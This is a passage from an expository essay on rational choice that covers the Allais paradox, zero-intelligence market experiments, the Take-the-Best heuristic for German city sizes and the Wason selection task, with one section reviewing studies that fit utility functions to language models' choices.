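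Savage saw that nobody could fit his theory perfectly. In a 1967 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

### Allais's tickets

Allais's choices, which earlier served to question the norm, also show the description failing. Chater and Oaksford present them as four lotteries with a hundred tickets each:

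| Lottery | Tickets worth $5 million | Tickets worth $1 million | Tickets worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 91 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 98 | 1 |

The two common preferences, for B over A and for C over D, conflict even if the utility of nothing is not zero. Write U(5), U(1) and U(0) for the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. Preferring B to A means that

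10 × U(1) + 90 × U(0) < U(5) + 8 × U(1) + 91 × U(0)

which simplifies to 2 × U(1) < U(5) + U(0). Preferring C to D means that

100 × U(1) > U(5) + 98 × U(1) + U(0)

which simplifies to 2 × U(1) > U(5) + U(0). The table shows where the conflict comes from. Take 90 of the blank tickets in A and make each worth $1 million, and the result is C. The same change turns B into D. Since both lotteries gain the same 90 tickets, the independence axiom implies that the change should not affect which of the two a person prefers. For most people it does, because it makes the million certain in C.

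An economist can reconcile these choices with the theory by redescribing the outcomes. Someone who wins nothing in D has given up a certain million, and regret might make that worse than winning nothing in B. If the two outcomes have different utilities, the contradiction disappears. This may be the right explanation, but the regret, like any adjusted goal, needs evidence beyond the choices it is meant to explain.

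Without a repair like this, the choices count against rational calculation as well as rational description, because someone who correctly worked out expected utilities from a fixed set of values couldn't have both preferences. She might still be calculating something else, and economists have proposed several other formulas that give up independence. The best known is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It assigns values to gains and losses instead of total wealth, and it gives small probabilities more weight than expected utility theory does.

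### A false account of the process

Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2010 that this kind of repair keeps the worst feature of the old theory. Someone who literally followed prospect theory, which behavioural economists present as more realistic than expected utility theory, would have to do all the same multiplication and addition and also transform the probabilities. Berg and Gigerenzer see prospect theory as another as-if model, whose extra parameters help it fit choices that economists have already observed. They think the as-if defence protects a false account of how people decide, because it lets economists ignore evidence about the process. They want economists to model the steps people actually take, such as what information they look up and when they stop looking, and to test these models on new data.

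Friedman had already argued that criticism of this type was largely irrelevant unless the critic could produce a different theory that predicted better over as wide a range. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer add that economists and psychologists address different questions, and that facts about the brain cannot refute a theory that makes claims only about choices.

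This is a fair answer as long as conditions stay roughly as they were when the economist fitted the model. Friedman himself said that a theory should include a statement of where it works. The usual formula for falling bodies works for a ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather. Physicists can predict that failure because they know about air resistance, which the formula leaves out. Economists who know nothing about how people decide have to discover the cases where their models fail one at a time.

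In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that many more new employees joined a company's pension plan once the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. The choices were the same as before, and opting in had required little effort, so a worker who weighed up a lifetime's consumption should have made nearly the same decision under either arrangement. An economist can fit the data afterwards by adding a strong dislike of filling in forms to the worker's utility function, but a theory of how people put off decisions could have predicted the change.

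### Traders who bid at random

Economists can also reply that they are mostly interested in markets, where one person's mistakes may not matter much. A 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder supports this reply, but not the belief that traders are rational. They replaced the traders in a laboratory market with computer programs called zero-intelligence traders. Each buyer had a private value for a unit of a good, and each seller a private cost. The programs made bids and offers at random, and a sale took place whenever a bid and an offer crossed. The programs had no memory, did not learn and did not seek profit. In one version, a budget rule also stopped buyers from paying more than their value and sellers from accepting less than their cost.

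Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gain divided by the largest total gain the market allowed. The random programs came close to 100% with the budget rule and did about as well as human traders in the same markets. Efficiency was lower without the rule, and far lower in some markets.

A small market shows how this can happen. Four buyers value a unit at $10, $8, $6 and $4, and four sellers have costs of $3, $5, $7 and $9. The largest possible total gain is $10, when the two buyers with the highest values get the two cheapest units. If the $6 buyer and the $7 seller also find partners, the total gain falls to $9. Large losses require several bad matches, such as the $10 buyer taking the $9 unit. Random bids rarely produce these, because that pair can only agree on a price between $9 and $10, while the $10 buyer and the $3 seller can agree on any price from $3 to $10.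 Without the budget rule, the $4 buyer may well buy the $9 unit, and if all eight trade, the total gain is $4 regardless of who trades with whom.

The price does not affect efficiency, because it only divides the gain between buyer and seller. A random seller may accept $3.10 for something that would have fetched $7, which is a poor choice for the seller but does not reduce the total gain. Gode and Sunder's human traders came closer than the programs to the profits that economic theory predicts for each individual. Efficiency is therefore a norm for the market, which can satisfy it even if no trader maximises anything.

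Gary Becker had made a similar point about consumers in 1962. A shopper who picks at random from everything she can buy with $12 will spend an average of $6 on apples. She will buy about six apples when they cost $1 each and three when they cost $2. Economists observe that people buy less of a good when its price rises, and the budget alone can produce this pattern.

These results support Friedman's claim that a theory can predict well with false assumptions about individuals. They also mean that an efficient market is no evidence that its traders are rational. However, Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the market's rules aren't always enough, because with some patterns of values and costs, zero-intelligence traders settle on prices well away from the theoretical ones. The experimenters also gave the programs a little good sense by imposing the budget rule, which real traders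 have to follow on their own or have someone enforce.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have begun to run economists' consistency tests on language models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to divide budgets between two goods in tasks about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. On the index that gave the apple buyer 0.75, the model averaged above 0.997 in every domain and scored higher than people in comparable experiments. Splitting every budget in half would have scored 1, so the result is weak evidence about how the model chose. Later work by Wen found that consistency dropped substantially when the prompt gave a model a role such as economist or biotechnology expert.

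Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went well beyond shopping. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They put each question in both orders, sampled repeatedly, and fitted a utility to every outcome. In their statistical model an outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

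P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models grew larger, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Their evidence shows that one ranking predicts many separate answers, which would not happen if the opinions were random or isolated. But, as with Savage's theorem, a good representation of choices does not establish the mechanism that produces them.

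They also trained probes, small models that extract information from a network's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility from the activity its description produced. In larger networks, the probes did nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to choices. The information is therefore present in the network, but to find out whether the network uses it to choose, a researcher would have to alter that activity and see whether the choices changed.

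Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, then picks one with a probability that rises with its score. This rule is mathematically identical to a standard economic model in which a person picks the option with the highest utility after random noise is added. Within a single question, any language model that works this way can count as a noisy utility maximiser, even if its scores are nonsense, so testing this description requires checking whether the model's choices are consistent across questions.

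Buchanan and Foster therefore asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. All twelve favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever there was one. Eleven scored above 0.95 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The models were much worse at ignoring things that should make no difference. When offered two identical portfolios labelled A and B, most models strongly favoured one letter. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two over the other. On a scale where 1 means no such change, scores ran from 0.12 to 0.92.

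The researchers note that a bias toward one of two identical portfolios is harmless. The same bias could still decide a choice between two nearly equal portfolios. The researchers removed it from most of their other tests by averaging over both orders of presentation, and the models' high transitivity scores reflect their choices after this correction.

Wider changes of context have larger effects. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make choices like those in Mazeika's study while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of the outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*,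 asked six models to put numbers on a user's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Those judgments concerned someone else's preferences, so they don't directly contradict Mazeika's findings. But they suggest that a model can rank things consistently and still lack a stable measure of how much better one is than another.

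If a model uses its fitted utilities to decide what to do, those utilities should also predict its behaviour in other tasks. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that they do. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these questions still ask for a preference, so a habit of favouring a certain painting would show up in both tests. Games are a harder test. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the preferences models expressed in answers to questions and tests whether they predict the models' choices in the last round of several games, where there is no future to plan for. The predictions were inaccurate, most consistently about how much money the models would earn for themselves.

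Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferred outcomes motivate models to work harder. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They promised that, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

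The models could do better work, since entries written with an explicit appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against entries from the same prompt without it. The promised outcome also affected their work in some cases. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries beat those written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and the harmful prompts may merely have triggered a trained reluctance. A person who doubted the sponsor might not try harder either. But Zhou and Ackerman's result does separate a ranking of outcomes from a reason to bring the better ones about, which a utility function in economics usually combines.

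## Judging city sizes from a single cue

Whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants is a factual question, so psychologists can measure how often a method of guessing gets it right. Economists have no correct answer against which to check a shopper's preference for apples over bread, so they can test only whether her choices are consistent with each other. Gigerenzer and Goldstein based their 1996 criticism of classical rationality on questions like the one about Hamburg and Cologne. Someone who uses their heuristic, Take-the-Best, ignores most of what she knows about the two cities but is right about as often as standard statistical methods.

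### How Take-the-Best works

The questions concern the 83 German cities that had more than 100,000 inhabitants after reunification. People answer from memory, and they may not have heard of some cities or may know little about them. They rely on cues, which here are yes-or-no facts that tend to go with size. The validity of a cue is how often it points to the larger city when only one of the two has the feature:

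v = P(a is larger than b | a has the feature and b does not)

Gigerenzer and Goldstein used nine cues:

| Cue | Validity | Share of pairs in which only one city has it |
|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 2% |
| Has hosted an exposition | 0.91 | 25% |
| Team in the top football league | 0.87 | 30% |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | 38% |
| State capital | 0.77 | 30% |
| One-letter licence-plate code | 0.75 | 34% |
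| University | 0.71 | 51% |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | 30% |
| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | 27% |

The capital cue is never wrong, but it distinguishes between the cities in only 82 of the 3,403 possible pairs, because there is only one capital. The university cue distinguishes between them in half of the pairs and is wrong in more than a quarter of those.

A person using Take-the-Best goes through these steps:

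1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she chooses it. If she has heard of neither, she guesses.
2. If she has heard of both, she recalls what she knows about them on the cue with the highest validity.
3. If she knows that one city has the feature, and doesn't know that the other has it too, she stops and chooses the first city.
4. Otherwise she moves on to the next cue. If she runs out of cues, she guesses.

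Suppose she has to judge whether Hamburg or Heidelberg is larger, and has heard of both. She knows that neither is the national capital, and she has no idea whether either has hosted an exposition. But she knows that Hamburg has a team in the top football league and Heidelberg doesn't, so she stops there and answers Hamburg, which is correct. She may also know that Heidelberg has a famous old university, but she never considers that cue.

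Take-the-Best decides by the first cue that separates the cities, and lower-ranked cues cannot overturn that decision. Suppose that city a has the best cue, with a validity of 0.9, while city b has the next two, with validities of 0.8 and 0.7. Counting cues favors b by two to one, and adding up their validities favors b by 1.5 to 0.9, but Take-the-Best selects a because only a has the best cue.

### The comparison with regression

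Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared Take-the-Best with five methods that combine all the cues. The most demanding was multiple regression, which predicts a city's population from a weighted sum of its cues. It uses the weights that best fit the known populations, allowing for overlap between cues.

The researchers simulated people who recognised between none and all of the 83 cities, and who knew between none and all of the cue values for the cities they recognised. They simulated 500 people for each combination, and each person answered all 3,403 questions. Regression was given the true populations to learn from, even for cities the simulated person didn't recognise. Take-the-Best still matched or beat every competitor on accuracy, with a best score of around 77%. Chater and colleagues report that it looked up only about a third of the cue values.

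The simulated people who knew the most did not get the best scores. In a pilot study with 26 Chicago undergraduates, the cities that the students recognised were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons, because people are more likely to have heard of large cities. Someone who recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them can use recognition on about half the pairs. She gets 80% of those right and half of the rest, for a total of 65%. If she then learns only the names of the other cities, she recognises both cities in every pair, so she has to guess and her score falls to 50%. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that American students did slightly better on German cities than on American ones.

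### Different methods, similar scores

In 2003, Chater and colleagues ran another comparison, against methods that psychologists and computer scientists already used as models of learning. They kept the 83 cities and nine cues but assumed that people recognise every city and know every cue value, so recognition played no part. They used each pair of cities in both orders, which gave 83 × 82 = 6,806 ordered pairs. They described each ordered pair by nine numbers, one per cue: 1 if only the first city had the feature, −1 if only the second did, and 0 if both or neither did.

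The nearest-neighbour method finds the stored comparison most like the new one and gives the same answer. An exemplar model combines the answers from all the stored comparisons, giving more weight to the more similar ones. The third competitor was a small neural network with nine inputs, two hidden units and one output. The last was a decision tree, which checks one cue at a time, like Take-the-Best, but can use several cues to reach an answer.

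Each method learned from a sample of the comparisons and was then scored on all 6,806. Take-the-Best led when the sample was small and came close to the others when the sample included most or all of the comparisons. Its lead on small samples may depend on which methods it was compared with. Chater and colleagues mention simulations by Magnus Persson and Peter Juslin in which two other methods, one of them a form of regression, beat it on small samples.

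Scores this close cannot show which method people use. Two methods that each get 75 out of 100 questions right may miss the same 25 questions, or miss entirely different ones and so disagree on 50. A person who scores 75 could be using either method, or neither. To find out, a researcher has to choose questions on which the methods give different answers, or watch what information people look up.

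Experiments of this kind have had mixed results. In a study published in 2000, Arndt Bröder varied the cues that a user of Take-the-Best would never reach, and found that they influenced his participants as a group. But 28% of individual participants in one experiment and 53% in another roughly fitted Take-the-Best or a similar rule. Ben Newell and David Shanks made people pay for each piece of information about two shares, and many kept buying information after they had found a cue that distinguished the shares.

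Experience may affect whether people use Take-the-Best. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2012), in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, describe a study in which people judged which of two houses was more likely to be burgled. The researchers classified 22% of graduate students as using Take-the-Best and the rest as weighing all the cues. Among convicted burglars, who reported an average of 57 successful burglaries, Take-the-Best predicted 72% of decisions. It seems to be one of several procedures people use, and some use it much more than others.

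### Why one cue can be enough

Gigerenzer and Goldstein treat the success of Take-the-Best as evidence against the classical norms. Chater and colleagues think the norms are still needed to explain that success. They also point out that regression is not itself a norm, because it assumes that the effects of the cues add up, which is true only in special cases. The laws of probability don't require this assumption, so outperforming regression does not amount to outperforming probability theory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein were aware of the difference and put "rational" in quotation marks when they applied it to regression and the other competitors.

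Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage, who worked with Gigerenzer, supplied part of the explanation in 1999. Suppose that the best way to compare two cities is to add up weighted cues, and that each weight is larger than all the later ones together, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. If city a has only the first cue and city b has the other three, a wins by 8 to 7. If the cities are level on the first cue, the second outweighs the last two by 4 to 3. In general, if the first cue on which the cities differ has weight wₖ and favours a, then

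a's lead ≥ wₖ − (wₖ₊₁ + wₖ₊₂ + … + wₙ) > 0

In this case, a person who stops at the first difference always gives the same answer as one who does the whole sum. But with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the second and third cues together can outweigh the first, so Take-the-Best sometimes gives a different answer from the sum.

Bayes' rule can show whether the German cues meet this condition. If the cues are independent given which city is larger, each cue multiplies the odds by v / (1 − v), which is about 10.1 for having hosted an exposition, 6.7 for a football team and 3.5 for an Intercity stop. (Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the logarithms are the weights.) If a has hosted an exposition but b has a football team and an Intercity stop, the odds in favour of b are 6.7 × 3.5 / 10.1, or about 2.3 to 1. Bayes' rule then gives b a 70% chance of being the larger city, but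 Take-the-Best selects a.

So the condition fails if the cues are independent. They overlap somewhat, though, and a cue that partly repeats another adds less than its validity suggests. Gigerenzer and Sturm list overlap between cues among the circumstances that favour Take-the-Best. But the average absolute correlation between the German cues is only 0.19, so overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation either.

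Scarce data also favour simple rules, because a method that estimates many weights from a few cases will get some of them badly wrong. Statisticians divide the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far off an estimate is on average, and variance is how much it varies from one sample to another. Suppose the correct weight for a cue is 4. A fixed rule that always gives it a weight of 3 has a squared error of 1, however much data there is. An estimate from n cases might be right on average but have a variance of 9/n. With four cases, its expected squared error is 2.25, which is worse than the fixed rule's. With nine cases the two errors are equal, and with thirty-six the estimate's error is 0.25.

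Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love connected this to Bayes' rule in 2018. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is what she believes before seeing the data, and the stronger her prior, the less the data change her beliefs. If her prior is that all cues deserve the same weight, then in the limit, as that prior gets stronger, she ignores the data and just counts cues. Parpart and her colleagues proved that Take-the-Best is also a limit of Bayesian inference, under a different prior that removes the effect of correlations between cues. When the prior has no strength, the result is ordinary regression.

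In their simulations, priors of intermediate strength did better than either extreme. The example above shows why this can happen. With nine cases, the fixed rule and the estimate each have an expected squared error of 1. The average of the two has half the bias and a quarter of the variance, each of which contributes 0.25, so its expected squared error is 0.5.

This is good evidence for Chater's side of the argument. Bayesian analysis explains why a simple rule can beat regression, predicts that its advantage will shrink as data accumulate, and suggests how to improve the rule. But using the rule doesn't make people Bayesians, because someone who judges city size by the football team alone has no prior about the weights of cues and doesn't need probability theory to reach her answer.

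### Can a heuristic be a norm?

In a further reply, Gigerenzer and the philosopher Thomas Sturm argue that research on heuristics can show how people *ought* to reason, as well as how they do. They evaluate a procedure by its ecological rationality, meaning how well it succeeds in a particular environment by measures such as accuracy and speed. They ask which procedures work in which environments, and they expect no procedure to be best in all of them.

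Their main example is investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of dividing money between assets to get the best balance of return and risk, but he divided his own retirement savings equally. A 2009 study by Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared equal division, known as 1/N, with Markowitz's method and 13 other optimising methods on seven investment problems. The optimising methods used ten years of stock data, and none of them consistently earned better returns than 1/N, which uses no data. With 50 assets, Markowitz's method would need about 500 years of data to outperform 1/N. Gigerenzer and Sturm conclude that an investor with 50 assets and less data than that should prefer 1/N. They add that this makes 1/N better than the alternative, but not necessarily the best rule.

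Gigerenzer and Sturm distinguish this from the usual defence of heuristics, which is that people accept some loss of accuracy to save effort. On that defence, the more elaborate method remains the ideal, and a person with unlimited time should use it. But an investor with unlimited time and ten years of data would still do better with 1/N. A critic might say that the optimising method is correct in principle and that people merely have to be careful about where they apply it. Gigerenzer and Sturm answer that it is unclear what "correct in principle" means when a simple rule is more accurate on the problem the method was designed for.

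Gigerenzer and Sturm are right that a theory of good outcomes does not by itself tell anyone which procedure to use. Choosing a procedure also requires facts about the environment, such as how many years of data exist. But the choice still depends on a standard of success that the heuristic doesn't supply. In the investment study, 1/N came first on one of three measures, the certainty-equivalent return, which is the guaranteed return that an investor would accept in place of a risky one. That measure comes from the theory of rational choice under risk. For city sizes, the standard is the truth. They accept such standards and say their argument leaves the rules of logic and probability in place in other domains.

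The success of simple rules is compatible with a principle of Bayesian decision theory proved by the statistician I. J. Good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person making a decision alone cannot expect to be worse off for receiving free information, though there are exceptions when her probabilities are imprecise. Good's principle applies to someone who updates a prior by Bayes' rule. The investor who uses ten years of data, and does worse than one who ignores them, follows Markowitz's method instead. As the study applied it, that method treats rough estimates as if they were exact, so using the data can lead to worse results.

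Take-the-Best may do without expected utility, but the encyclopedia gives another reason to think it doesn't escape the classical norms altogether. Its user needs a consistent ranking of the cues. If she ranked football above trains, trains above universities and universities above football, she would not know which cue to check first.

### Choosing a procedure when thinking has a cost

If different procedures suit different circumstances, one can ask which procedure would be best for a creature with a particular brain. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this question into a method. It extends Anderson's rational analysis by building in the limits on the mind's computing power. The researcher specifies which basic operations the mind can perform and what each one costs, and then derives the best procedure that can be built from them. In simplified form, the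 best procedure is the h that maximises

expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of carrying out h

The cost includes the time and attention that the person could have spent on something else.

Suppose a right answer about two cities earns 10 points. Take-the-Best is right 75% of the time after looking up three cues, and a method that combines all nine cues is right 77% of the time. If looking up each cue subtracts c points, Take-the-Best averages 7.5 − 3c points and the full method averages 7.7 − 9c. Take-the-Best scores higher when c is more than 1/30. When c is 1/10, it averages 7.2 points and the full method averages 6.8.

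This looks like the trade-off between accuracy and effort that Gigerenzer and Sturm consider incomplete. But Lieder and Griffiths also give a version in which the best procedure depends on the limited information that a person or her ancestors have obtained about the environment. In that version, a simple rule can be best even when thinking takes no effort, because a more elaborate rule would have too little data to work with.

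One objection is that working out the best procedure is harder than answering the original question. Someone who calculated whether a fourth cue was worth looking up would use more effort than she could save. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve this problem directly, because evolution, learning and cognitive development have already solved it for most decisions. They contrast their approach with the economist George Stigler's 1961 theory of shopping, in which the buyer herself weighs the time spent comparing prices against the money saved.

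Resource-rational analysis is therefore a rational description of how people come to have their procedures. The researcher does the optimising, just as an engineer does the aerodynamic calculations for a wing. But the analysis claims more about the mind than Anderson's method does, because it predicts people's steps as well as their answers. Whether those steps amount to rational calculation depends on which basic operations the mind is assumed to have. In one illustration, Lieder and Griffiths allow the mind to count and to recall things from memory but not to apply Bayes' theorem. The best procedure built from those operations could then involve no probabilities. If the mind can draw samples from a probability distribution, the best procedure might be an approximate form of Bayesian inference.

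Assumptions about how much time and effort a strategy takes need independent support, just as assumptions about goals and environments do, and for Take-the-Best they are uncertain. Chater and colleagues point out that the heuristic saves time only if people look up cues one after another. The brain seems to handle many cues at once when it understands speech, and if it does the same here, it might combine nine cues as quickly as it finds the best one. According to the encyclopedia, the usual accounts of how little effort the heuristic takes also leave out the work of learning the validities and ordering the cues. Lieder and Griffiths themselves say it is too early to know how close people come to the resource-rational ideal, and that people may have to rely on further heuristics to choose between heuristics.

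Gigerenzer and Sturm describe a 2006 study by Rüdiger Pohl, who asked people about pairs of Swiss cities. Recognising a city's name is a good guide to its population (validity 0.86) but almost useless for judging its distance from Interlaken (validity 0.51). When participants judged population, 89% relied on recognition, but only 54% did when the same people judged distance. A fixed habit of choosing the familiar name would not have produced this change, and few participants can have had much practice at guessing distances to Interlaken. They may have had a general idea that large cities are well known and that fame has little to do with location. Someone could use that idea to decide whether recognition was relevant without calculating its validity or the advantages and disadvantages of relying on it.

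## Choosing cards to test a rule

Researchers disagree about how people reach their answers in the four-card task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, and about which answer is right. Most people give an answer that is wrong by the rules of logic but right according to one analysis based on probability. Researchers who study guesses about city sizes also disagree about how people reach their answers, but anyone can look up which city is larger.

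### Wason's four cards

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are A, K, 2 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards does one have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

Psychologists write the rule as "if p, then q", where p stands for having a vowel and q for having an even number. The A is the p card, the K is not-p, the 2 is q and the 7 is not-q. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule, so the logically correct choice is to turn the A and the 7. The 2 can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

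In results that Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason published in 1970, 4% of people chose the A and the 7, 46% chose the A and the 2, 33% chose only the A, and 7% chose the A, the 2 and the 7. In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater (1994) pooled results from 34 versions of the task with 845 participants. On average, 89% chose the p card, 62% the q card, 25% the not-q card and 16% the not-p card.

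People are also hard to talk out of their choices. In one experiment, Wason questioned participants about what might be on the hidden sides and finally turned over the not-q card to show them the p on its back. Even then, only 42% chose p and not-q. Some who had first chosen only the p card responded to the discussion of the not-q card by adding both that card and the q card.

The standard behind the "correct" answer came partly from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute a general law but never confirm it. On this view, a scientist should run only experiments that could refute the hypothesis. Oaksford and Chater point out that many philosophers of science have since abandoned this standard. They replace it with one from Bayesian statistics. They suggest that someone testing whether eating tripe makes people sick might reasonably ask a person who feels sick whether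 he has eaten tripe, because a yes would make the hypothesis more credible.

### How much a card can be expected to tell

Oaksford and Chater treat the task as a choice between two hypotheses. Either every p comes with a q, or p and q are independent, so that a card with a p is no more likely than any other to have a q. The best card to turn is the one expected to reduce uncertainty about these hypotheses the most. They measure uncertainty in bits:

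uncertainty = −P(rule) × log₂ P(rule) − P(independence) × log₂ P(independence)

Uncertainty is 1 bit when the two hypotheses are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain.

Suppose that they are equally likely at the start, and that 10% of cards have a p and 20% have a q under both. A hundred cards would then divide up as follows:

| | p and q | p, not-q | not-p, q | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
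| Rule holds | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Independence | 2 | 8 | 18 | 72 |

The p card is certain to have a q on its other side if the rule holds and has a 20% chance of one under independence, so the overall chance of finding a q is 60%. By Bayes' rule, a q would raise the probability of the rule from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and leave 0.65 bits of uncertainty. A not-q would refute the rule and leave no uncertainty. The expected uncertainty after turning the card is therefore 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, and the expected gain is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits.

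The q card has a 50% chance of having a p on the back if the rule holds and a 10% chance under independence, or 30% overall. Finding a p would again raise the probability of the rule to 0.83, leaving 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Finding a not-p, which has a 70% chance, would lower the probability of the rule to 0.36, leaving 0.94 bits. The expected uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.94 = 0.85 bits, for a gain of 0.15 bits.

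Turning the not-q card could refute the rule but probably won't. If p and q are independent, the card has a 10% chance of a p on its back, so the overall chance of a refutation is 5%. The other 95% of the time, the probability of the rule rises only from 0.5 to 0.53. The expected gain is about 0.05 bits. The not-p card has an 11% chance of a q on its back if the rule holds and a 20% chance if p and q are independent, so its expected gain is about 0.01 bits.

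The 1994 version of the model differs slightly. It keeps the proportion of q's among the not-p cards the same under both hypotheses, because a rule about p's makes no claim about the other cards. The overall proportion of q's is then higher if the rule holds. If it still averages 20% across the two hypotheses, the results are:

| Card | Gain with q equally common under both hypotheses | Gain in the 1994 version | People who turn it |
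|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.61 | 0.67 | 89% |
| q | 0.15 | 0.10 | 62% |
| not-q | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25% |
| not-p | 0.01 | 0 | 16% |

The order of the cards is the same in both versions and matches people's preferences. In *Optimal data selection*, a 2003 revision, Oaksford and Chater adopted the assumption that q is equally common under both hypotheses. They also added a parameter for exceptions, such as a car that fails to start when someone turns the key.

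The order depends on p and q both being rare. If 40% of cards have a p and 50% have a q, the gains are 0.31 for p, 0.24 for not-q, 0.12 for q and 0.09 for not-p, so the best two cards are p and not-q, the ones that logic requires. Oaksford and Chater argue that people assume rarity by default, based on everyday life. Most things are not ravens and most things are not black, so someone who wonders whether ravens are black would learn little by inspecting things that aren't black.

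Wason's own rule doesn't fit this default very well, because five of the twenty-six letters are vowels and half of all whole numbers are even. With these proportions, the q card is worth 0.03 bits and the not-q card 0.10, so under the model, Wason's answer is better than the popular one. Oaksford and Chater reply to a similar point that people may judge by how often they see vowels in print, or extrapolate from other rules. But vowels are even more common in print than in the alphabet, so the explanation has to rely on extrapolation.

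The model also has to explain why people don't turn every card. Each card in the worked example has some expected gain, so a person who faced no penalty for turning cards should turn all four. Oaksford and Chater assume that looking at irrelevant data carries a penalty, and they claim only that the more informative a card is, the more often people choose it.

### Changing the probabilities

If people's choices follow expected information, they should change when p and q become more or less common. Kris Kirby tested this in experiments published in 1994. Participants checked whether a computer had made mistakes printing cards with a number from 0 to 1,000 on one side and a plus or minus sign on the other. In one condition the rule was that a card with a 0 has a plus, and in another that a card with any number from 1 to 1,000 has a plus. Each number was equally likely, so p was very rare in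 the first condition and almost universal in the second.

When p was common, 73% of participants turned the not-q card, compared with 49% when it was rare. In a second experiment, the share who turned it rose from 40% to 53% to 61% as the proportion of p's went from 1% to 50% to 90%. Oaksford and Chater's model predicts these increases, because a not-q card is more likely to have a p on its other side when p's are common.

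The results for the q card fit the model less well. The model predicts that people will turn this card less often as p becomes more common. The share who turned it did fall in the first experiment, from 60% to 41%, but it rose from 50% to 56% in the second and from 39% to 61% in the third. Oaksford and Chater report correlations of 0.87, 0.90 and 0.69 between the model and the three sets of results, but these correlations cover all four cards together, so they obscure the model's failure on the q card.

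Later attempts also gave mixed results. In 1999 Klaus Oberauer and colleagues varied how common p and q were in several experiments and found little sign of the predicted pattern in people's choices. Oaksford and Chater list this as one of four studies whose findings were said to be inconsistent with their model. In 2003 Oaksford and Wakefield presented the cards one at a time, so that people experienced the frequencies while choosing, and reported the predicted changes. Probabilities therefore seem to affect choices in some circumstances, but nobody has shown that they reliably do so in the way the model requires.

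An older experiment by Johnson-Laird and Wason offers further, though not very specific, support. They told participants that a collection contained 15 black and 15 white shapes, each a triangle or a circle, and asked them to test the sentence "All the triangles are black" by requesting as few shapes as possible. Every participant asked for all 15 white shapes, any of which might have been a triangle, and none asked for more than nine black ones. Oaksford and Chater explain that half of the shapes were black, so q was no longer rare and the not-q items were more informative. But logic requires the same choice, and participants may have found this easier to see because the rule covered thirty objects in two boxes.

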